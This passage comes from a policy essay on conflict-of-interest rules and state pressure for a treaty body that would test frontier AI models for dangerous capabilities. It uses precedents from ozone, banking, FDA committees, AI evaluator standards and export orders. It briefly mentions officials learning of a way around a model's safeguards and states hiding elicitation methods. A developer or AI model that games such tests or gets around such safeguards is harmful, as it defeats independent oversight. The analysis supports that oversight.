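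The member states ordered a review of the committee in March 2004 but had trouble agreeing on what counted as a conflict. UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) collects their draft proposals. The United States wanted members to declare if they worked for an interest that an exemption might harm, which would have included companies that made alternatives. It also wanted them to declare if they advised their government on its negotiating position. Australia proposed that members who worked for the government behind a request should speak only when asked. These were bargaining positions, but the American point about harmed interests is fair. On an elicitation body, an engineer from the market leader's closest rival would have a conflict whenever the leader's model was discussed.

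In 2012 the states adopted common rules for the panel and all its committees. The main ones on nomination and disclosure are as follows:

- Governments nominate the panel's members and the committees' co-chairs, and the Meeting of the Parties, where all member states are represented, appoints the panel. Co-chairs appoint the ordinary committee members, in consultation with the panel, after each nomination has gone through the expert's government.
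- The panel publishes a list of the expertise it has and the expertise it lacks, and updates it every year.
- Members declare their interests annually, along with whoever funds their participation, and report any important change within 30 days.
- A member may withhold commercially confidential information, but must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
- A strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, and neither is a past interest that can no longer affect the work. A pending job application is one.

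According to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a later decision also asked the secretariat to give member states access to the nomination forms so they can examine candidates before appointing them. The declarations are now public on pages such as UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*.

The committees still include people with industry knowledge. Helen Tope, who co-chairs the committee on medical uses and chemicals, is an independent consultant to industry and governments, according to the declaration UNEP publishes. A co-chair of the fire suppression committee, which now covers halons, is a retired aerospace engineer who worked on halon replacements for more than 36 years, UNEP reports.

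The rule on confidential information would cause trouble for an AI body. Engineers at frontier developers can't freely disclose what they are working on, and an engineer who kept silent about an unreleased model would have to leave the discussions where she knew the most. The ozone rules soften this a little by letting an expert who withdraws over a conflict still answer her colleagues' questions.

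### Banks that had no seats

Banking is a test of whether keeping companies off a committee prevents them from having a role in its rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold, consists of central bankers and supervisors. Its 2004 agreement, Basel II, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate part of their capital requirement.

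Ranjit Lall's *From failure to failure* (2012) argues that large international banks shaped Basel II to their advantage, helped by early access to the people drafting it. Kevin Young's *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) finds that the banks had plenty of access but more limited influence, because the committee often resisted their demands. Both could be right if the banks won the main point, the use of their own models, but lost many arguments over details. For an elicitation body, the equivalent main point would be who runs the tests.

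*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined loan records in Germany and found that banks systematically understated risk under rules that let them use their own models, and did so more where they had more to gain. The banks were applying a rule rather than writing it, but the lesson for AI is fairly direct. A developer that runs its own elicitation would have the same incentive to report a low score, and a strict standard would help only if inspectors could repeat some of the tests.

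### Industry's part in AI standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that a little over half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Defenders of the arrangement can answer that writing the standards requires people who build the systems, and that national standards bodies, rather than individual companies, vote on the finished text.

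That answer is partly right. A head count can't show who won an argument, and a consultant may have no client with a stake in it. But a final vote gives limited protection when the voters can't tell whether a technical choice is lax. By then the drafters have also decided which options the voters will see. The same would be true of an elicitation standard that company engineers drafted and state delegates approved.

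Companies can contribute drafts without a seat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published guidance on assessing dangerous capabilities, including elicitation. The guidance is voluntary, but it could save a technical body time. If the companies have agreed that a competent test includes some step, none of them can easily tell a treaty body that the step is impossible.

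### Would rivals keep one another honest?

Supporters of industry seats sometimes answer the worry about capture by arguing that frontier developers compete fiercely, and that an engineer from one can often see through another's excuses. If a company claimed that nobody used its model with retained reasoning switched on, a rival whose customers used a similar feature would know better.

Competition probably works well for disputes like that, over one company's model, but it works less well for setting the general level of the standard. Suppose a treaty bans models with a cyber time horizon above 16 hours, and the leader's best model is at 15 hours and its rival's is at 7.5. A stricter standard would put the leader's model over the limit at once. But at the pace UK AISI estimated, the rival is less than five months behind, so its next model might be over the limit too. Each company would know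 that a stricter standard would eventually affect its own models, which gives all of them a reason to prefer a modest token budget.

A company that expects to stay behind the leader might still accept a strict standard and a smaller market in exchange for equal standing with the leader. How many companies would accept this depends on how much they expect to earn from models above the standard's limit, and their current investment suggests they expect to earn a great deal.

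The companies also share some interests. None wants inspectors to publish how it trains its models, and all would prefer to run the tests on their own machines. On these points, six competing developers on a committee would give roughly the same advice.

A technical body could use this pattern when it weighs what companies say. Their agreement that a small elicitation budget is enough would be weak evidence, because they would all benefit if the body believed it. Their agreement that a large budget is necessary would be much stronger evidence, unless they could all afford it and hoped newcomers could not.

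## Whether conflict-of-interest rules work when the pool is small

A technical body with no industry seats could still be full of people who owe something to a company, because most experts in elicitation learned it at a developer or with a developer's permission. Conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to make such people safe to appoint. Whether they do depends a lot on the kind of tie, so take three invented candidates with ties to the same frontier developer:

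- Ines left the company eight months ago and still holds shares that she can't freely sell.
- Tomas is a professor whose laboratory runs its experiments on computing credits from the company.
- Ruth works for a nonprofit evaluator whose contract with the company comes up for renewal in the spring.

All three are good at the job. Suppose the body is about to decide whether cyber tests must allow 50 million tokens per task or only 2.5 million, and the company's next model would probably cross the trigger at 50 million.

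### What financial ties do to votes

Some of the best evidence comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with such an interest would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds, or about an 83% chance on the same assumption.

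On drug committees, members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. This may not be a reason for a technical body to prefer people who have worked with several developers. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, and a competitor may gain if the product fails. But a token cap applies to every developer, so a member with ties to four of them might have four reasons to favour a lower cap.

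An earlier study suggests that biased votes may rarely change a result. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Where they could recount the votes without the conflicted members, the margin became less favourable to the drug but the outcome never changed. This is somewhat reassuring for a large committee with lopsided votes, but one biased vote is enough to change the result on a body of fifteen that splits eight to seven.

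Companies tend to pay experts who already like their products, so neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind. If that explains the votes, removing the money would not change them, and only choosing different members would help.

### Disclosure

Disclosing a tie informs other people of it but doesn't remove it. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, which makes it attractive in a small field. It is useful only if it comes before people rely on the work.

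Disclosure came too late in the case of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had barred the group from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians who wrote them that an AI lab was funding the work, but had not named the lab.

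OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, it scored about 10%, but this was a different version of the model, probably with a smaller computing budget and on a somewhat different set of problems. With earlier disclosure, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have asked about access before the score became news. A technical body could require declarations before nomination and refuse anyone whose contract forbids them to say who is paying.

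Even timely disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Other students, who had a closer look, advised them. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but too little to make up for the exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

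Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects others to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, and she may feel freer to do so once she has warned them. The researchers found similar effects in later experiments with house prices (2011).

Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it turned it down more often, so that they would have nothing to disclose. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure reduced bias in settings where professional norms put the client first, such as medicine. Laboratory games with small payments are a weak guide to any committee, but it makes sense that the results differ, because disclosure does most good when people can still avoid the conflict.

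Tomas can perhaps find other computing, and he might do so if his credits were going to be published. Ines can't get rid of her shares this month, and Ruth can't cancel her employer's contract, so disclosure would only warn their colleagues. That still has some value on a technical body, because members can check much of what Ines says, whereas the guessers in the experiment had no way to count the coins. If Ines claims that scores level off at 2.5 million tokens, someone can run the test at 50 million.

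Declarations should also be public, unlike those of the UN's AI panel, so that journalists and rival companies can point out what is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

### Recusal

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, relies on recusal, which keeps a conflicted member out of a particular decision. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Kalkar and colleagues report that under AEF-1, people should withdraw from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it.

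Recusal works reasonably well for an evaluation, which concerns one company. Ines could leave the room when the technical body discusses her former employer's request for a special harness. But the token cap affects her shares just as much, although no company's name is on the agenda. If she had to withdraw from every rule that might affect the company, she would have little left to do. And if six of the fifteen members withdrew from the vote on the cap, five people could decide it.

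Companies could also use a strict recusal rule to keep members they dislike out of a vote. A developer that expects a member to vote against its interests could offer the member's university a generous supply of credits a month beforehand, creating a tie that forces the member to recuse. The body would need rules that members must refuse such offers and that a tie a company creates after a member's appointment doesn't automatically bar the member from voting.

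In the FDA study by Lurie and colleagues, at least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members withdrew. Committees seem to find it hard to exclude people they invited for their expertise. A member who withdraws may still talk to colleagues informally, and the ozone treaty's rules allow the member to answer their questions.

### Selling the shares

A sale ends the financial stake, which disclosure and recusal can't do, but Ines may not be able to sell. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only in rounds that the company approves, so requiring her to sell would let her former employer decide when she could join the body. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are, wouldn't help either, because she would know what was in it.

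The body could hold a candidate's seat open until she can next sell her shares, and let her work as a paid adviser in the meantime. It could also let her give the shares to a charity. None of these options is very attractive to someone whose shares may be worth more than she would earn in several terms, and the people with the largest holdings are likely to be those who worked on the most successful models.

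Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold shares directly in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They note that many AI companies are in stock indices, so an auditor may own a little of one through a fund. Such a small indirect holding seems a poor reason to exclude anybody. A member with $200,000 in a fund that invests 5% of its assets in a developer's parent company has $10,000 in that company. If a ban cut the parent company's share price by a tenth, she would lose $1,000.

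A sale doesn't address Tomas's credits or Ruth's contract. Ines would also still have friends at the company, and she may still believe its models are safer than outsiders think.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period requires former employees of a tested company to wait before joining the body, or former members of the body to wait before joining a tested company. Brundage and colleagues recommend both kinds for auditors. A one-year rule would keep Ines out for another four months, and a two-year rule for sixteen.

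The drawback of waiting two years is that expertise goes out of date. UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, a pace at which it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Ines could keep up by spending the time at a government institute or an independent evaluator, but those organisations would need to accept people straight from developers. Waiting also doesn't affect her shares, so she could return after two years with the same stake.

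Restrictions on the next job may matter more, but the evidence on them conflicts. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, their findings fit the idea that lawyers who want a job in private practice enforce the law more aggressively to show their skill. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found the opposite among credit analysts, who gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. The results may differ because law firms want to hire formidable lawyers, while companies that sell bonds benefit from friendly ratings.

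A developer might want either technical skill or favourable decisions from Ruth. If she found a way to draw out a hidden ability, any developer's safety team would be impressed. If she argued for a token cap that got the company's best model banned, its managers might remember that instead. Her skill would probably appeal to the developer either way, so the risk is greatest in decisions that need judgement but little technical skill, such as when testers may stop.

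AEF-1 doesn't deal with this well. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, as the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluator with money from the charity of his father, an investor in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is deliberately absurd, but Ines could do a milder version by moving her shares to a cousin.

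A ban on joining any frontier developer for a year after leaving the body would be easier to accept if the body paid members' salaries for that year. Developers may object less than one would expect. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods as one way to protect a developer's trade secrets when evaluators work on site, since an evaluator who has seen one company's secrets could take them to another.

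### Consulting and salaries

The drug committees give the clearest support for a ban on consulting, because membership of a company's advisory board was associated with by far the largest difference in votes. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that hopes to sell these services to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

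Such a ban is easy to avoid if it covers only what people call consulting. It would miss Tomas, who receives no fee, and Ruth, whose employer sells evaluations. For a technical body, the ban would have to cover anything of value from a frontier developer, including credits, travel and prizes. Like the European panel's bar on contracts, it would need an exemption for arrangements that only give testers access to a model.

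A salary from the body would replace Ruth's wages while she serves. But if she is only on leave, she could still lose her old job, because the evaluator may have to shrink if the developer doesn't renew its contract. The body could guarantee her a year or two of pay after her term, whatever happens to the evaluator.

Tomas's conflict comes from his students' need for computing, not from his salary, and they will still need it while he serves. The body could supply an equal amount from its own budget, or his university could pay for it. This would probably cost more than his salary, but it would end the conflict and keep him in his laboratory, where he would stay up to date. Ines's pay would also make little difference if her shares were worth several million dollars.

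### Pooled funding

Under most current arrangements, AI companies choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities could try another agency. They propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator governed by neither companies nor evaluators would assign the work and pay for it as milestones are met, and nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

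They cite several precedents:

- The US body that oversees auditors of public companies lives on fees that the law requires those companies to pay.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and carmakers. One committee chooses the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors.
- Meta put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts. The board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

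Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies set up the funding pool themselves, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. This could happen sooner than a law, but the companies could presumably stop paying if they became unhappy with the fund. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that companies should have no board seats.

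A mandatory pool is the most useful tool for Ruth, because someone else would assign the work and her employer would no longer need this developer to renew. Tomas could apply to the pool for computing. The pool would not affect Ines's shares.

Ruth's employer would still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models. NPR reported a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. A pool would also need a treaty right of access for whichever evaluator the administrator picks.

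Fees that depend on companies' current sales are also risky, because banning a popular model would shrink the fund that pays for testing. A treaty could instead charge a fixed sum for each training run above a certain size, or take the money from states' dues, though dues would make the evaluators more dependent on governments.

### From auditing a company to writing a standard

Almost all the AI rules so far are for people who evaluate or audit a particular company. The main independence terms are these:

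| Rule or proposal | Status | Main terms on independence |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | voluntary, December 2025 | recusal for direct shares; no pay that depends on findings; disclosure of financial dependence |
| Brundage and colleagues | proposal, January 2026 | no direct shares for lead auditors; limits on income from one client; cooling-off in both directions |
| Kalkar and colleagues | proposal, November 2026 | no advisory services to evaluated companies; mandatory pooled funding |
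| Illinois SB 315 | law, with yearly audits from 2028 | auditors "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | law, with state approval of verification organisations | applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |

The two laws do little to ensure that auditors are independent, at least as Kalkar and colleagues describe them. Illinois names no authority to decide who qualifies as an auditor, and the developer hires the auditor. An auditor paid by a company isn't financially independent of it in the plainest sense, so the law presumably means that the auditor should have no stake beyond the fee. California's agency can examine an organisation's independence before approving it, but developers don't have to use an approved organisation. Neither law would help a treaty body decide whether to appoint Ines.

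The ban on shares would also work for people who write standards if it covered every frontier developer, because a standard applies to all of them. An auditor with shares in a competitor of the evaluated company has a conflict too. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

Limits on the income that members of a technical body get from AI developers should apply to the total, not to each developer separately. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client threatens independence, though they suspect the figure may have to be higher in AI, which has a few large clients. An evaluator that earned 10% of its income from each of four developers could pass a 10% test for each client and still get 40% of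 its income from companies that would prefer a lax standard.

The rule against pay that depends on findings would work here almost unchanged, and it should count a second term as pay. Recusal would work badly, for the reasons Ines's case shows. A smaller idea from Kalkar and colleagues may be worth copying, which is to let a company challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but not choose the replacement. If companies and states could both challenge candidates for the technical body this way, each side would look for ties that the other hoped would go unnoticed.

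Many of these rules were written by people who would have to follow them. Evaluators drafted AEF-1, and the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know where the difficulties are, but they also have a reason to judge the arrangements they already use acceptable.

### Strict exclusion or graded rules

Strict exclusion bars anyone with a current or recent tie to a developer from the body. It is simple to apply, and outsiders can check whether it was followed. Graded rules would forbid some ties, limit others and require only disclosure of the rest.

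As a made-up example, suppose 200 people in the world have enough practice. Half of them hold shares in a developer or left one in the past two years, which leaves 100. Half of those work for organisations that depend on developers' money, which leaves 50. If one in five would accept the job, strict exclusion yields ten people for fifteen seats, before any limits on nationality. A graded rule that admitted people like Ruth, on condition that the body paid them, would yield twenty. Nobody has measured the real fractions, and different ones would change the result, so a body could easily have either enough candidates or too few.

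The strictest rule on membership could leave the body more dependent on developers for advice by creating a shortage of experts. If the members can't tell whether a harness suits a new model, they will have to ask the company that made the model.

Brundage and colleagues favor graded restrictions. If a long cooling-off period excluded too many people, recent company employees could still work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else led it. Any departure from the usual safeguards would need a justification and prominent disclosure. They admit that a lead auditor might lead in name only while a subcontractor did the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

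In a small field, almost every case is an exception. The body wants a conflicted expert because few others know what she knows, and the same will be true of the next candidate. The FDA had a similar problem with its advisory committees. Congress told it in 2007 to grant fewer waivers to conflicted advisers, then lifted the cap in 2012 amid complaints that the committees had become hard to fill. Each waiver may have been sensible, but in the earlier years that Lurie and colleagues studied, most meetings had at least one disclosed conflict.

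This reply is strong against exceptions that the body can grant itself whenever it is short of people, but weaker against exceptions with a fixed limit. A treaty could allow at most three of the fifteen members to serve under a waiver, and require somebody outside the body to decide on each waiver and publish the reasons. Waivers could expire after a single term, by which time the body should have trained others. On those terms, Ruth is a good candidate for a waiver if the body pays her and her employer's funding comes from a pool. Tomas wouldn't need one once he had another source of computing. The body can still ask Ines questions, but she shouldn't join until she has sold her shares, however good she is, because a direct stake in the outcome is the one tie that the rules can remove completely.

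### Shared outlook

Even if Ines has sold her shares, Tomas has new computers and Ruth draws her salary from the treaty, they may still agree about most things because they trained with the same people and read the same papers. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and company staff. They think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but they leave political and ideological conflicts for further research.

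Bak-Coleman (2026) is harsher in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations developed with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The same people also appear at several organisations. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, has worked for both OpenAI and Longview, a philanthropic adviser.

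These links are evidence of a close circle, but not of whether its members would lean towards strict or lax standards. Bak-Coleman is not a neutral judge either. He calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank one, and he would bring that outlook to the committee.

Financial rules can't do much about members' opinions. Members can sell their shares but not their views, and a two-year wait may not change those views. Recusal would do harm, because anyone who has thought seriously about dangerous AI has a view on it, so only people who hadn't thought seriously about it could vote. The ozone treaty's rules sensibly don't treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest.

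Choosing people with different backgrounds should help more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to bring in several organisations with different views and let them explain where they disagree. A technical body could add a bank's security engineer, a statistician from drug trials and a biologist who has never worked on AI. They would know less about elicitation at first, but they might ask why everyone else considers 2.5 million tokens normal.

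The body could also test for bias directly. Competent, well-meaning forensic examiners sometimes see what they expect to see, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing one method forensic laboratories use to deal with this, mixing unannounced simulated cases into routine work. Members of the technical body could receive test records with the developer's name removed, including a few for which the organisers already know what the model can do. Members who read every ambiguous record as harmless, or every record as a threat, would stand out. This would catch errors about what a model can do, but it wouldn't settle how much risk the world should accept, because no record has a known answer to that question.

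## How a state could bend the body, and what would limit it

A developer that wants a lax standard has to persuade someone with public power, but a government already has that power. It issues passports and security clearances, funds universities, and can order a domestic company to deny certain testers access to its model. Conflict-of-interest rules would miss much of this, because a loyal civil servant who owns no shares and has never worked for a developer would pass every test of financial independence.

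In AI, the interests of states and companies are also unusually hard to separate, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The UN's AI panel found that the United States controls about 75% of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity and China about 15% (Abdulla, 2026, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*). In most countries a strict standard would ban a foreign company's product, but in the United States or China it could ban a domestic company's best model, which the intelligence services may also want to use.

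The figures are only a rough guide to who can build dangerous models, because companies can rent computing power abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Choosing members and putting pressure on them

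The simplest way for a state to influence a body is to choose who sits on it or runs it. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could get the chair of the IPCC, Robert Watson, replaced. A year later the American government backed Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson in a vote of the member states. Pachauri also had support from developing countries, so the memo may have made no difference. The change didn't weaken the IPCC's findings either. In its next assessment, in 2007, the IPCC expressed more confidence that humans were warming the climate.

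Pressure on a sitting member can be harder to see. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, served in a personal capacity on a UN human rights body that asked him to write a report. Romania kept him from travelling to present it and told the UN he was ill. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that his UN immunities applied even against his own government. His report reached the UN about two years late.

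A government can also pressure the institute a member will return to. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the US institute, CAISI (now renamed CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more money. The institute has stopped publishing its research, and in April it lost a new director within days of hiring him. An expert on leave from CAISSI could reasonably wonder how voting against an American company would affect her return.

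### The secretariat, the budget and the border

The secretariat of a technical body would draft its papers, hire its consultants and decide which test runs members saw first, so a state that hosted or paid for the secretariat could shape a decision before anyone voted. Oweke describes how governments setting up the UN's AI panel were unwilling to leave its secretariat to the UN's digital office and turned to a working group of several agencies. Sharing the job makes it harder for one state to control the secretariat, but he also notes that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and lobby governments to get them.

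The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, shows what a large contributor can do. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of its budget, campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani. Washington accused him of mismanagement. He said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have complicated the case for war. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

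A host country also controls who can attend. In 2019 the UN Disarmament Commission did not hold its formal session in New York, after Russia objected that a senior delegate had no American visa. Members without visas could join most committee business by video call, but they could not work in a secure laboratory. Security clearances raise the same problem, because the state that owns a classified report on attackers decides which members may read it.

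### The order on Fable 5

A government can also cut testers off from the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was built on Mythos with safeguards to block its strongest hacking abilities. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

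The dispute was partly about elicitation. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without it. A technical body would have to settle disputes like this one over how much one narrow success shows about what attackers could get from the model.

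The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security problems itself, and a small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to DW. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

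Suppose a similar order arrived while a technical body of fifteen, two of them American, was testing a model. The other thirteen members would lose access at once, along with any foreign staff, even if the body's laboratory was in California. The two Americans could finish the tests, but their colleagues would have to either accept results they couldn't reproduce or record no result. If the treaty let a company sell a model until the body found it had crossed the trigger, the delay would benefit the company. The treaty could remove that advantage by forbidding release until the tests were complete.

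The June order hurt the developer, so it is evidence of a state's power over access rather than of an attempt to protect a company. Its motive is disputed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme national-security hawkishness. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. A government in such a dispute might want a standard that works against one domestic developer but not another.

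Britain had similar trouble that autumn, without any legal order. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations did, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

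The reversal suggests that Washington can tolerate testing by a close ally. But an informal request was enough to put UK AISI's access in doubt, even though it is perhaps the most experienced government tester in the world. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, it could see a foreign network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

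A treaty could require its members to exempt the body's testers from export controls, but the United States limited a comparable promise under the chemical weapons treaty. The Senate's terms of ratification forbade sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

### Secret methods and convenient tests

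Intelligence services have reason to hide their best elicitation methods, because a method that draws out a model's hacking ability is also a way to hack. Without lying to anyone, a state could keep such a method secret and know that its own company's model was over the limit, while the body, testing with weaker methods, recorded it as under. No such case is public, but a successful one would probably stay secret.

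Cryptography provides a documented case of a state shaping a technical standard for its own purposes. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a generator for such numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the generator might be able to predict its output. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had weakened the standard deliberately, and NIST dropped the generator the next year. Experts from several allied countries later resisted two unrelated NSA ciphers at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because they no longer trusted the NSA.

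An elicitation standard would also contain settings that few delegates could judge. The settings most useful to a state would have a respectable technical justification. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American models are mostly available only through their developers. Suppose the standard required testers to train open-weight models further but to test closed models with their safeguards on. This would reflect the access attackers usually have, but it would also make Chinese models look more dangerous than American ones of equal ability, and it would ignore the chance that someone steals a closed model. China could argue for the opposite rule, with full testing for closed models and light testing for open-weight ones, on the grounds that the public can already examine them.

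Test results can serve a country's interests even when the tests are sound. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been right, but a Chinese delegate would have trouble accepting CAISI as a neutral judge.

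### Why some countries prevail

A large industry does not guarantee influence over standards. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies about private international standard-setting. European companies did better than American ones on product standards at ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Most European countries have one national body that hears about proposals early and settles a common position, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations. In accounting, American companies did better because the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe had many.

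By this reasoning, China might do better on a technical body than its 15% of computing power suggests. Its ministries and companies could agree on a token budget before the first meeting, while American developers might still disagree with one another and CAISI would have only $10 million a year to follow the subject. But Büthe and Mattli studied bodies that could write a standard without permission to examine anyone's product. A technical body would need a developer's home state to admit its testers, which gives Washington leverage that European manufacturers never had.

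The evidence from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, is also mixed. Stacie Hoffmann, Dominique Lazanski and Emily Taylor argue in *Standardising the splinternet* (2020) that the ITU suits China because governments have more weight there than in the engineers' groups that set most internet standards. They examined Chinese proposals to the ITU, including "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Huawei promoted. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the agency from 2015 to 2022, but Western governments and engineering groups opposed New IP and the ITU did not adopt it. Evidently, a friendly secretary-general can't get a standard adopted when other powerful members oppose it.

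American influence at the ITU has depended partly on a willingness to walk away. In 2012 the United States and dozens of other countries refused to sign a revised telecommunications treaty that 89 states had accepted. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argues that powerful states often decide who takes part and under which rules. He found that weaker states won more over radio frequencies, where they had votes in the ITU and could interfere with other countries' broadcasts. States without AI developers can't interfere with a training run, but together they could keep untested models out of their markets.

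### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

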